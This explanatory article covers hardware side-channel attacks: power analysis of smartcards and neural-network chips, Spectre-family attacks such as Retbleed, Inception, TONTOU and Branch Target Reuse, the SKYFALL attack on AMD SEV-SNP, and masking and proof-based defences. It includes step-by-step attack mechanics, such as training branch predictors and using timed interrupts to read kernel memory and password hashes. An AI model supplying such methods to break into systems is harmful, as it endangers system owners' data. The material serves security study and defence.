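The public first heard of the problem on 6 June 1998, when the *Australian Financial Review* warned of "a ruinous security problem" affecting millions of cards in mobile phones and payphones, according to SecureIDNews' *A new license fee for every smart card?* (2005). More alarming articles followed. Three days later, Kocher told a mailing list in *Differential Power Analysis* (1998) that details of three related attacks were now online. His company, Cryptography Research, said it had already been working on the problem with card makers for a year and a half.

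The New York Times quoted industry executives as saying that they already knew about the attack and that it wasn't really a problem. Metzger (1998) mocked them in *Kocher's power monitoring attack in NY Times*. But Science News (1998) reported that companies had begun to adopt countermeasures, and that an electronic cash system used by Visa checked for unusual account activity, which could limit the damage from a broken card.

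The following year, Kocher and colleagues reported extracting keys from almost 50 products, and said that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews. The attacks were cheap to repeat and left the card undamaged, so its owner would have trouble noticing them. According to Anderson, banks put off adopting smartcards for two or three years during this period. By January 2005, SecureIDNews reported, Cryptography Research was asking chip and card manufacturers to pay to use its patented countermeasures against power analysis.

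### Chips that run neural networks

Power analysis can work on any chip that combines known data with a secret. For example, a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, numbers set during training that its owner may want to keep secret. An attacker who knows the input can try to recover a weight in the same way as a key byte, by guessing its value, predicting the result of the multiplication and checking whether the prediction matches the power trace.

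*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks of this kind. In one, researchers used correlation to recover weights from a network's convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image. Another, BarraCUDA, recovered such weights from the electromagnetic emissions of Nvidia graphics processors. Copying an entire large model would be much harder than stealing an AES key, because the model may have billions of weights, while an AES-128 key has only 16 bytes. Some layers also leak more about their weights than others.

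Power traces can also reveal a neural network's input. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used an FPGA's power traces to reconstruct the images a network was processing on it, even though the attackers didn't know the network's weights. This would matter for a camera or medical device that processes private images locally. Attackers don't always need physical access to collect traces. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025) note in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* that software can collect them through monitoring features built into some processors, such as Intel's.

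A power trace can even reveal information about a network's training data. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) tested whether they could tell from the power trace alone if a particular image had been in a network's training set. For a network trained on patients' records, this could reveal that someone had a certain disease. Earlier attacks of this kind used the network's answers, since networks tend to be more accurate and confident on examples they were trained on.

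They trained four networks on similar images and ran them on a copy of the target chip, collecting 16,000 traces, half from images in the training sets and half from other images. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart and applied it to the target network. The clearest differences came near the end of the computation, when the chip compares the scores for the possible answers and picks the highest.

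They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random training image gets a higher score than a random image from outside the training set. Guessing would give 0.5. Across four sets of images, two types of network and two chips, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.91. In the best case, an attack with full access to the network's output probabilities reached 0.94.

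But the network in that best case had memorised its training images to an unusual degree. It classified 94% of them correctly but only 19% of new ones, so a trace that showed whether the answer was right already gave a strong clue to whether the image came from the training set. When the researchers used only images that the network had classified correctly, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.69. Even with all images included, the attack identified only about a fifth of the training images when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the others.

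The attacker also needs physical access to the device, a matching chip, similar training data, the network's architecture and the correct label for the image. The attack gets weaker as the network gets better at handling new data. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, increasing the training set from 200 images to 5,000 lowered the attack's AUC from 0.79 to 0.57.

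## Why can data be read from work a processor has discarded?

Apple's prefetcher loads data on a guess. Nearly all fast processors also run instructions on a guess, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. In January 2018, researchers including Paul Kocher announced that this discarded work leaves traces in the cache that attackers can use to read memory they have no permission to read. The researchers named the attack Spectre. A related attack, Meltdown, became public at the same time.

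### Running ahead on a guess

Programs are full of branches, where the next instruction depends on some value. Fetching that value from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles. In speculative execution, the processor predicts which way the branch will go and carries on from there while it waits for the value. When the value arrives, the processor checks its prediction, which has saved time if it was right. If it was wrong, the processor discards the results, restores its registers (the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on) and takes the correct path.

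The predictions come from records of earlier branches. *TONTOU*, a paper Trujillo and Yan presented in August 2026, describes the main kinds. For a conditional branch, which either happens or doesn't, the processor tracks what the branch usually did before. An indirect branch takes its destination from a register or memory and can lead anywhere, so the processor records earlier destinations in a branch target buffer. Function returns have their own predictor, the return stack buffer. Each function call adds the address that comes after it, and each return removes the latest address.

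Every program on a processor core shares the same predictors with the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which can access all of the computer's memory. The processor identifies a branch by only part of its address, or by a scrambled summary of the path that led to it. An attacker can therefore run branches that the processor can't distinguish from the kernel's, influencing predictions about code the attacker can't change.

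### Spectre, step by step

The first variant of Spectre gets past a bounds check, a test that an index lies inside an array. Suppose a program keeps 16 public numbers in memory, with confidential data further along, and handles each request like this:

```
if index is less than length:
    value = numbers[index]
    fetch line number "value" of a table
```

The table has 256 lines, one for each value a byte can have, and each occupies its own cache line, as programmers call the blocks in which a cache stores data. In an ordinary run, the check stops any request for a position outside the array. The attack goes as follows:

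1. The attacker sends many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker clears the table and the array's length from the cache, then asks for position 1,000, which holds a secret byte. Suppose the byte is 83.
3. While the processor waits for the length to arrive from main memory, it predicts that the check will succeed. It reads the secret byte and fetches line 83 of the table into the cache.
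4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the byte, so the program never receives it.
5. Line 83 is still in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 lines, and the fast one reveals that the byte was 83.

The attack needs both reads. The first fetches the secret from an address the attacker already knows, so its trace in the cache reveals nothing new. The second uses an address that depends on the secret, so its trace reveals the secret's value. The attacker can repeat these steps at other positions to read the program's memory one byte at a time.

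Programmers mostly deal with this variant one check at a time. Trujillo and Yan describe two usual methods: adding an instruction called lfence, which halts speculation until the check is complete, or masking values so that mispredicted code can't use them. (Masking here means overwriting a value, not splitting it into random shares.)

Code without a bounds check can also be vulnerable. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) gives the example of a function with one branch for command A and another for command B. No command can be both, but the processor may mispredict and run both branches. The first branch puts a number supplied by the caller into a register that previously held a memory address, and the second reads from the address in that register. The caller can therefore make the processor read from any address, and a tool that looks for unsafe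 array accesses would probably miss this vulnerability.

### How Meltdown differs

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program tries to read a byte of kernel memory, so the attack doesn't need vulnerable code in the victim. At the time, operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's address map, because this was faster, and relied on the processor to block access. The affected chips, which were mostly Intel's, did block the read, but only after passing the byte to the next few instructions. Those instructions could use the byte to choose a cache line, as in step 3 above.

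Meltdown had a fairly clean fix. Operating systems removed almost all of the kernel's memory from programs' address maps, and later processors withheld the byte. Spectre has no equivalent fix, because the victim's own code reads the secret from memory it is allowed to read. The processor could wait until every branch is certain before reading anything, but that would lose much of the speed of speculation.

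### Correct by the documented rules

The processor in the Spectre example did nothing that its documentation ruled out. A processor's instruction set architecture defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. Baumann, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Triosecuris*, explain that caches and similar mechanisms belong to the microarchitecture, which the instruction set does not expose and should not affect the results of computations. After the wrong guess, the registers and memory held what they would have held without speculation. But the instruction set did not specify which lines would be in the cache, or how long the next read of line 83 would take.

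The program was correct too. Its programmer could prove from the instruction set that no request for position 1,000 could pass the check. The proof leaves out only the instructions that the processor runs and then discards, which count as never having run under the instruction set's rules. This is the gap between specification and timing that Lampson described in 1983. Testing the chip against its specification wouldn't have revealed the leak, because the chip met its specification.

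Constant-time code has the same limitation, because a wrong prediction can send the processor down a path that the program would never take. The problem also extends to RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use. RISC-V defines the results of instructions but not the contents of the cache, so a RISC-V chip that speculates can leak data too.

### From retpoline to saferet

In the second variant of Spectre, the attacker trains the predictor to direct an indirect branch in the kernel to a disclosure gadget, which is existing kernel code that reads a byte and uses it to choose a cache line. The processor runs the gadget speculatively, and the attacker reads the trace left in the cache. Most of the fixes that Trujillo and Yan review try to remove the effects of the attacker's training from the predictor before the kernel uses it.

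Retpoline, introduced in 2018, replaced the kernel's indirect jumps with return instructions and put a harmless address on the return stack before each one. AMD first recommended a simpler method, which put an lfence before each jump, but researchers showed that this was not enough. Retpoline assumed that processors always predict returns from the return stack. In 2022, an attack called Retbleed exploited cases where they don't. On Intel processors, an attacker could empty the return stack, and the processor then took its prediction from elsewhere. On AMD processors, a misleading entry in the branch target buffer could override the return stack's prediction.

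AMD's next repair, jmp2ret, sent all of the kernel's returns through a single return instruction and cleaned the branch target buffer's entry for it whenever the kernel started running. This relied on the return stack being safe to use. In 2023, Trujillo and two colleagues showed that it wasn't. Their attack, Inception, exploits the fact that AMD processors sometimes predict a branch where the program has none. If the processor predicts a function call that doesn't exist, it adds an address to the return stack before detecting the error. By planting predictions of such calls, the attackers could fill the return stack with an address of their choice.

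AMD replaced jmp2ret with saferet, which makes a real function call just before every return. The call puts a harmless address on top of the return stack, so the processor always wrongly predicts a return to that address and then corrects itself. Saferet relied on nothing changing the return stack between the call and the return, which are separated by only one instruction.

Intel's newer processors instead keep predictions learned from ordinary programs separate from those used in the kernel. Attackers got around this by manipulating the record of recent branches, so Intel recommended clearing that record on entry to the kernel or isolating it in hardware. The kernel's own branches can still cause wrong predictions about each other. *Training Solo*, a paper from the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, describes attacks of this kind, including one that exploited a hardware flaw to read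 kernel memory at 17 kilobytes a second.

### TONTOU and the gap after cleaning

Trujillo and Yan noticed that all these repairs clean or isolate a predictor some time before the processor uses it. Their attack, TONTOU (short for "time of neutralization to time of use"), contaminates the predictor during that gap.

Attackers can use interrupts to change the predictor after the kernel has cleaned it. An interrupt makes a processor pause its current work to deal with something else, such as a keypress or an expired timer. An ordinary program can set timers with a precision of billionths of a second. The attacker sets one to expire while the kernel is working on the attacker's request, hoping the interrupt falls just after the cleaning. The processor then runs the kernel's interrupt-handling code, which changes the predictor before the original work resumes. System designers had generally treated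 interrupts as harmless because the handling code belongs to the kernel.

Trujillo and Yan combined this method with Inception to get around saferet. They planted phantom calls that took effect during the interrupt and put the attacker's chosen address back on the return stack. The kernel had already cleaned the return stack before the interrupt, so when it resumed, its next return used the attacker's address.

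The gap in saferet is two instructions (six bytes) long. According to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, the processor usually gets through them within tens of billionths of a second. To make the gap last longer, the researchers used another program on the same core to push those instructions out of the cache, so the processor had to wait for them. With a well-chosen kernel request, between 5% and 12% of attempts interrupted saferet. In about 2%, the attacker also controlled the contents of two registers, which was necessary to choose what to read.

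On Intel processors, the attack relies on the record of recent branches. An interrupt leaves a similar record each time, so triggering one before a training branch and another before the victim's branch can make the processor confuse the two. The researchers tested four processors by adding suitable code to the kernel and counting how often a misprediction reached it:

| Processor | Protection | Mispredictions per 100,000 attempts |
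|---|---|---|
| Intel Cascade Lake | Software that clears the branch record | 37 |
| Intel Arrow Lake | Hardware isolation of the branch record | 220 |
| AMD Zen 2 | saferet | 750 |
| AMD Zen 4 | saferet | 0 |

On Zen 4, Inception left the top entry of the return stack intact, although Trujillo and Yan think a later version of Inception might work. The Arrow Lake result surprised them because earlier work had found that its protection completely disabled this kind of prediction in the kernel. They found no mispredictions on an older Intel processor with a protection of the same name, and suspect that Intel changed how the protection works between generations.

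The researchers built a complete attack only for Zen 2, on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and a standard Linux kernel with its default protections. The attacker needs permission to run an ordinary program on the machine. The attack must first locate the kernel's code, which Linux puts at one of 488 places in memory to make attacks harder. This step and two similar ones succeeded in all ten trials, in a median time of about nine minutes. The attack could then read any kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second, with 91.97% accuracy.

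At that rate, copying all 16 gigabytes would take about a century, so an attacker has to know what to look for. Trujillo and Yan looked for the file that stores a scrambled form, or hash, of the administrator's password. A failed attempt to change the password makes Linux load this file at the start of a 4-kilobyte page, and the file begins with the word "root". Sixteen gigabytes hold about four million such pages. To avoid searching them all, the attack filled more than 10 gigabytes with its own marked data and skipped those regions. It found the file in 5 of 10 attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. An attacker who copied the hash would still have to guess passwords and check each one against it.

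AMD confirmed the behaviour and has since released a patch, which users receive with operating system updates. Intel also confirmed it and paid the researchers a bonus, but told them it saw no need for a new fix because practical exploitability "depends on many factors". Intel's *TONTOU* (2026), a notice published on 10 August, adds that the company has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors and that its existing guidance covers related attacks. Arm, whose processors the researchers did not test, classed the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not "actively protect against".

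Intel has a point, since the researchers tested its chips only with code they had added to the kernel, and they made the gap much longer by having the kernel copy 8,192 bytes during it. But the researchers point out that Intel's existing guidance doesn't mention interrupts, that Linux's default protections don't stop the mispredictions, and that earlier researchers found suitable disclosure gadgets in the real kernel. A complete attack on an Intel chip would be harder than the one on Zen 2, but probably not impossible.

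Cleaning the predictor again after each interrupt should work on AMD processors but could make matters worse on older Intel ones. The Intel attack needs the branch record to be the same before both branches, and cleaning would ensure that it always is. Newer Intel processors have an instruction that should prevent this.

### Predictions for code that no longer exists

In September 2026, VUSec published *Branch Target Reuse*, which describes an attack that exploits predictions the processor keeps for too long. The attack involves just-in-time compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions as those programs run. Web browsers use them for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel uses one for small filter programs that ordinary users can supply. When such a compiler replaces old code with new code, the processor runs the new instructions but may keep predictions based on where the old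 code's branches led.

The attacker first has the compiler generate code and runs it, so that the processor records the code's starting point as the target of a branch. They then get the compiler to delete that code and put new code in the same memory. The next time the branch runs, the processor speculatively jumps to the old starting point, which is now in the middle of the new code. Instructions on Intel and AMD processors vary in length, so starting partway through one can make the processor decode the same bytes as different instructions. An attacker can therefore hide a disclosure gadget inside what look like ordinary numbers in a filter program.

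VUSec's exploit reads kernel memory at 8 bytes a second on recent Intel processors, despite all the protections enabled on them. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the exploit obtained the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes on a standard installation of Ubuntu 24.04. It can read at most about 2,400 bytes in that time. It finds the hash by following the kernel's list of running programs to the program that has loaded the hash.

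The researchers did not build a full attack on Firefox, but they showed that old predictions survived long enough for one and estimated a leak of tens of bytes a second. In Oracle's GraalVM, which runs untrusted programs in a protected area, the compiler's other activity erased the old predictions before the researchers could use them. The chip companies replied that processors can already clear the predictor and that software should use this feature. Linux now clears it on every core when a filter program reuses memory that held an earlier one, and Oracle has also deployed a fix.

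### Reading a protected virtual machine

Cloud customers have to trust the company that runs the server, because the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can normally read their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory and restricts access to it so that customers don't have to trust the company. *SKYFALL*, an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, bypasses this protection using a different kind of guess.

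Checking every slot in a cache set would take too long, so AMD's processors compare a short hash of the address to guess which slot holds the data, then check the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly use data from the wrong slot before the full check catches the error. Earlier attacks exploited this with the addresses that ordinary programs use. SKYFALL showed that the processor also computes such hashes for physical addresses and for some of its own internal memory, so an attacker can reach data that even the hypervisor isn't allowed to read. As in Meltdown, the data reaches later instructions before a check is complete, and no branch has to be mispredicted.

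The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the researchers got a virtual machine's data into the cache. The hypervisor deliberately makes the virtual machine fail to start. By then, the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state, and it doesn't clean this up as it usually would. The researchers recovered register contents this way, including a disk-encryption key. They had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in its registers, but say that a real attacker could use an existing technique to advance the machine step by step to that point.

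The attacker must already control the hypervisor. This would make the attack pointless on most computers, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers from such an attacker. AMD has issued new microcode (the processor's built-in software), dated 12 August, and planned to give server makers a further update in November. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that, for three other side-channel flaws in AMD's Turin processors, customers also have to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines.

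### Defences with a proof

Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues at MIT and AMD say that existing repairs for the second variant of Spectre are often ad hoc and specific to one attack and one processor design. They propose two software methods that try to keep secrets out of the attacker's reach on any processor design. Baumann and colleagues took another approach with Triosecuris, a defence formerly called SpecIBT. They defined what a program may leak and proved that the defence stays within that limit.

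It builds on a method called speculative load hardening. After every conditional branch, the program checks whether it is on the right path, using arithmetic that the processor doesn't predict, and sets a flag if it isn't. While the flag is set, the program changes the address of every read to zero. In the earlier example, a mispredicted request for position 1,000 would read from address zero, so an attacker could learn nothing about the secret byte from the cache.

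This fails if the attacker can misdirect an indirect call, because the processor may then jump past the instructions that set the flag. Intel's control-flow protection, CET, helps by allowing indirect calls to land only where the program has placed a marker, such as at the start of a function, but the attacker can still choose the wrong function. In Triosecuris, the program therefore stores the intended destination in a register before each call, and each function begins by comparing that register with its own address. The two always match in a normal run, so if they differ, the processor must have mispredicted the call, and the function sets the flag. A similar check covers returns.

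Baumann and colleagues proved that a program protected this way leaks no more with speculation than the original program leaks without it. The proof checker Rocq has verified their proof, which is about 6,800 lines long. The guarantee applies to any program, not just constant-time code, but the protection doesn't remove leaks the original program already had. For example, a lock that stops checking a PIN at the first wrong digit would still reveal the PIN through its timing.

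The proof also assumes that CET works during speculation, which Intel has confirmed for some of its current processors. The operating system must clear the return stack when it switches between programs, and a processor setting must stop returns from using the branch target buffer. Baumann and colleagues also assume that only real function calls add entries to the return stack. Inception had already shown that this is false for AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, so the proof doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover attacks like Meltdown and SKYFALL, which don't depend on mispredicted branches.

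Nobody yet knows how much Triosecuris would slow programs down. Baumann and colleagues proved their result for simplified programming languages and an idealised version of CET, and have not built the defence into a real compiler. Triosecuris adds its own checks to those of speculative load hardening, so it would almost certainly slow programs more than that method alone.

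## How much leakage and prior knowledge does an attack need?

The amount of data an attack needs depends mainly on how strong the leak is compared with the noise, and on what the attacker knows beforehand. Of the attacks described so far, the one on an electronic lock needed only one recorded run. Brumley and Boneh sent a web server about 1.4 million queries, and attacking a Bluetooth chip from 15 metres away took about five million encryptions.

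### Signal-to-noise ratio and mutual information

Measurements of a device vary from run to run, partly because the data changes and partly for every other reason. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two:

SNR = variance caused by the data / variance caused by everything else.

The smartcard that Kocher and colleagues measured had a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.06. Its average power differed by 5 units depending on one bit of the S-box output. Each average was 2.5 units from the midpoint, so the signal's variance was 2.5² = 6.25, while the noise had a variance of about 104. The noise includes the effect of the chip's other work, even on the other seven bits of the same byte.

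Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about the secret a signal removes on average. A random byte has 8 bits of uncertainty, and a perfect measurement of its Hamming weight removes about 2.54 of them on average. The amount depends on the weight, since a weight of 0 leaves only one possible value and a weight of 4 leaves 70.

Measuring the same byte again would add nothing, so most power attacks need the device to process varying data. When the device combines the same key byte with a new data byte, the S-box output changes and its weight gives new information about the key. At 2.54 bits each, four perfect measurements could in principle identify a key byte.

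With noise, each measurement supplies much less. If the noise follows a bell curve, one measurement can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + SNR)

bits. For the smartcard this is 0.042 bits, about a sixtieth of what a perfect measurement of the Hamming weight would give.

### Estimating the number of traces

Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, wanted chip designers to be able to estimate, before building a chip, how many measurements an attack on it would need. His approach leads to a formula for that number in correlation attacks.

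Suppose the right key guess has a true correlation of ρ with the measurements and every wrong guess has a true correlation of zero. With few traces, a wrong guess can still score well by luck. Statisticians usually handle this with Fisher's transformation, which replaces a measured correlation r with ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). After n traces, the random error in the transformed value has a variance of about 1/(n − 3), so the gap between the right guess and one wrong guess has a variance of about 2/(n − 3). If the attacker wants the true gap to be z times its standard error, then

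n ≈ 3 + 8 (z / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)))².

Setting z to 3.719 gives the right guess a 99.99% chance of ranking above any particular wrong one, and therefore at least a 97% chance of ranking above all 255 wrong values of a key byte.

| True correlation of the right guess | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 95 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 |
| 0.01 | about 277,000 |
| 0.001 | about 28 million |

For small correlations, the logarithm is close to 2ρ, so the formula becomes roughly 28/ρ². Nagpal (2024) concludes from this in a university lecture, *Power Analysis Attacks*, that halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed, and doubling the noise variance doubles it. These two rules agree because the SNR is roughly the square of the correlation when the leak is weak.

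Averaging repeated runs doesn't much reduce the total number of runs an attack needs. If an attacker averages 1,000 recordings of the same encryption, the variance of the random noise falls a thousandfold. The attack then needs about a thousandth as many averaged traces, but each one takes 1,000 runs.

For the smartcard, the correlation between the single bit and the power was about 0.24, for which the formula gives about 470 traces. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000, so the spike for the right key byte stood out clearly.

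The formula's weak point is its treatment of wrong guesses. *Best Information is Most Successful* (de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, 2019) calls the formula "untrustworthy in practice" because it assumes that the scores of different guesses are independent. *One for All, All for One*, a paper on predicting success rates, cites two other studies that found wrong guesses sometimes have nonzero correlation.

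The problem is worst if the attacker predicts the value just before the S-box, X ⊕ K. Nagpal points out that changing one bit of the key guess then changes the predicted Hamming weight by only 1. A guess with one wrong bit reaches three quarters of the right guess's correlation. A guess with all eight bits wrong has a correlation as strong as the right guess's but opposite in sign, so the attacker can rule it out only by knowing whether a 1 uses more power than a 0 on that chip. The S-box scrambles these relationships, which makes its output a much better target.

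So the formula is a good guide to how the number of traces grows, but it is less reliable for the number itself. Attackers who use a crude leakage model also get a lower correlation than the device allows, so the formula's estimate then depends on their model as much as on the device.

### A limit on every possible attack

A designer would rather know how many traces the best possible attack needs, including attacks nobody has invented yet. De Chérisey and colleagues derived a lower limit from information theory. Let the secret have n bits, all values being equally likely, and let I be the most information that one trace can carry about it. If an attacker succeeds with probability P after q traces, then

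n − (1 − P) log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − H₂(P) ≤ q × I,

where H₂(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the attack succeeds. The left side is the information an attacker must have to succeed that often. The right side is the most that q traces can supply.

If the attack must always succeed, P is 1 and the left side is n, so the attacker needs at least n/I traces. At the smartcard's 0.042 bits per trace, an 8-bit key byte requires at least 190 traces. An even chance of guessing the byte requires about 3 bits, or 72 traces. These limits apply to an attacker who uses only the leak from that one bit at that one moment. Also using the other bits, or other parts of the trace, would increase I, so fewer traces could be enough.

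De Chérisey and colleagues state their result for one key byte, but the same reasoning works for a whole key. If each trace carries at most 0.01 bits about an entire 128-bit key, recovering the key from the traces alone takes at least 128/0.01 = 12,800 traces. If each trace instead carried 0.01 bits about each of the 16 key bytes, the total would be 0.16 bits and the minimum would fall to 800 traces, because the attacker can use the same traces for all the bytes.

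An attacker with a fast computer can also stop measuring early and search the remaining keys, as Bernstein did after his timings had given him 105 bits of an AES key. Someone willing to try 2⁴⁰ keys needs only about 88 bits from the traces, which lowers the minimum number of traces from 12,800 to about 8,800. *Characterisation and Estimation of the Key* therefore argues that security evaluations should consider an attacker's computing budget as well as the number of traces. Béguinot and Rioul (2025), in *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks*, connect the two by using mutual information to estimate how far down the list of candidates the right key is likely to be.

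De Chérisey and colleagues compared an approximate form of their limit with real attacks, using recordings of a DES chip from the DPA Contest, a public competition. The chip's SNR ranged from 0.064 to 0.151 across the cipher's eight S-boxes. The predicted minimum for 99% success ranged from 107 to 243 traces, while an ordinary correlation attack needed 190 to 450. The attack used between 1.2 and 2.3 times the minimum, so even a perfect statistical method could cut the number of traces by little more than half, unless it combined measurements from several moments in each trace.

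In *One for all*, Mangard, Oswald and Standaert (2011) found that, in a formally defined but practical setting, mutual information and the number of traces an attack needs are equally suitable measures for comparing how vulnerable devices are to differential power analysis.

### When a signal carries no information

The limit rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. A side-channel attack forms a chain: the secret affects what the device computes, the computation affects the measurements, and the attacker turns the measurements into a guess. Information about the secret can get lost at each step, but no step can add any. If K is the key, X the measurements and G the guess, then

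I(K; G) ≤ I(K; X),

where I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B. If the measurements carry no information about the key, the guess can't either. The attacker's chance of finding an n-bit key is then 1 in 2ⁿ, the same as without any measurements. A better neural network or a faster computer would not help.

In the keyboard attacks, language models turned noisy guesses into accurate text by supplying knowledge of English, not by extracting more information from the sound. That knowledge reduced the uncertainty that the sound had to resolve. A random password of ten lower-case letters has 47 bits of uncertainty. If the attacker knows that the victim chose it from a list of a million common passwords, it has at most 20 bits, and a leak far too weak to reveal the random password may be enough.

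Signals that each reveal nothing about a secret can also reveal it when combined. Let M be a random byte and U a secret one. M carries no information about U, and neither does U ⊕ M, which is equally likely to take any value whatever U is. But an attacker who has both can XOR them to get U. The theorem therefore protects a secret only if everything the attacker can observe, taken together, carries no information about it.

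It is also hard to establish that a signal carries no information, because a failed attack shows only that one method failed. Nagpal warns that two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other, so an attack based on correlation can miss a leak that another method would find. Kocher (2015) writes in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis* that an evaluator can show conclusively that a device is insecure, but "evidence of security is more open-ended".

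### Splitting a secret into shares

Masking uses the fact that U ⊕ M and M are useless separately. The device computes with these two shares instead of U, and picks a new M for every encryption. With three shares, it would pick two random bytes, M₁ and M₂, and compute with U ⊕ M₁ ⊕ M₂, M₁ and M₂.

*Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a device that leaks the sum of the Hamming weights of its two shares, plus noise. If U is 00 in hexadecimal, the shares are identical and the sum is twice the weight of M, which can be any even number from 0 to 16. If U is FF, every bit that is 1 in one share is 0 in the other, so the sum is always 8. The average is 8 for every value of U, so an attacker who compares averages, as in ordinary differential power analysis, learns nothing about U.

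The variance of the sum does depend on the secret. It is 8 − H(U), where H(U) is the Hamming weight of U, so it falls from 8 when U is 00 to 0 when U is FF. The attacker therefore has to measure the spread of the traces, and noise makes this much harder than measuring an average. If the noise has variance σ², the error in an average over n traces is σ/√n, so the number of traces needed grows as σ². The error in an estimate of the variance is roughly σ²√(2/n), so the number grows as σ⁴.

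Each further share adds another factor of σ². If σ² is the noise variance divided by the signal variance for one share, the number of traces grows roughly as follows:

| Noise variance, relative to the signal | One share (no masking) | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures are multipliers, not trace counts. On the smartcard, the noise variance was about 17 times the signal variance, so if the rule held exactly, a second share would raise the estimate from about 470 traces to roughly 8,000, and a third to more than 130,000.

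The top row shows that masking does little to protect a low-noise device. In the ASCAD recordings, an attack that combined measurements from pairs of points in time found a masked key byte with 620 traces, probably because the small chip made little noise. Masking does make it useless to average repeated encryptions, because the device uses different random bytes each time and the averages come out the same for every secret.

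Cheng and colleagues found that when a device uses masking, an information limit based on the shares is far too pessimistic for the designer, because it counts information that the attacker can't use. Most of what each trace reveals is about that run's random byte, which the device never uses again. The information about the shares keeps growing as the attacker collects traces, but the information about the key byte can never exceed 8 bits. When Cheng and colleagues counted only information about the secret itself, the limits in their simulations were close to the performance of the best possible attack.

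### What the proofs of masking assume

In *Towards Sound Approaches to Counteract Power-Analysis Attacks* (1999), Chari, Jutla and colleagues considered a secret bit split into several shares, each of which leaks with normally distributed noise. They gave an early proof that the number of measurements needed to tell whether the bit is 0 or 1 grows exponentially with the number of shares.

That covers a secret at rest, but a device also has to compute with it. Exclusive-or is easy, because the device can process each share separately. Multiplying two bits is harder. If a = a₁ ⊕ a₂ and b = b₁ ⊕ b₂, then

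ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂,

and two of these products mix shares of a with shares of b. If the device computed a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ on the way, that value would always be 0 when a and b are both 0, so it would leak information about them. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, in *Private Circuits* (2003), solved this by adding a fresh random bit r at the right moment. The shares of the result become

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ r and c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ ((r ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁).

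The order of the brackets matters because r has to hide a₁b₂ before the device adds a₂b₁. The amount of work grows with the square of the number of shares.

Their proof concerns an attacker who can read the exact values on a limited number of wires and sees nothing else. With enough shares, those values reveal nothing about the secret. But an attacker measuring power gets a noisy view of every wire at once.

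In *Unifying Leakage Models* (2014), Duc, Dziembowski and Faust showed that a sufficiently noisy measurement of a wire is no more useful to an attacker than learning the wire's exact value with some small probability and otherwise learning nothing. If a secret is split into three shares and that probability is 0.1 for each, an attacker gets all three only once in a thousand tries. A circuit that withstands an attacker who reads a few exact values therefore also withstands one who gets sufficiently noisy measurements of every wire.

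The guarantee this gives for an actual chip can be very weak. De Chérisey and colleagues examined a later bound, by Duc and colleagues, for an unmasked device with an SNR of 0.00001. The bound guarantees only that an attacker needs at least 4 traces, while the best attack needs about 1.5 million. De Chérisey's own bound gave 1.3 million. The team concludes that Duc's bound is mainly useful for showing that extra shares have an exponential effect.

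All these proofs assume that the shares leak independently, so that no part of the signal depends on two of them at once. Real devices often violate this. If a chip writes M into a register that still holds U ⊕ M, its power use depends on the number of bits that change. That number is

H((U ⊕ M) ⊕ M) = H(U),

the Hamming weight of the secret itself. The program never combined the shares, but the register did, and an ordinary correlation attack works again. Dedicated circuits have a similar problem. Signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, so its output may flip back and forth before it settles, and the number of flips can depend on several shares together.

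The noise can also be lower than the proof requires. In the multiplication above, each share of a is multiplied by each share of b, so a device with ten shares uses each share ten times. An attacker can average over these uses within a single trace. Adding shares therefore makes each one easier to read, and Duc, Dziembowski and Faust's result requires the noise to increase with the number of shares. A designer has much less control over the chip's noise than over the number of shares.

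### What attackers know beforehand

Nearly all the attacks in the preceding sections assumed a published algorithm. This is reasonable, because cryptographers have long designed ciphers to be secure even if an enemy knows everything except the key. The attacks would not work without knowledge of the algorithm. To sort traces by a bit of S[X ⊕ K], the attacker has to know that the device computes this value and have the table S.

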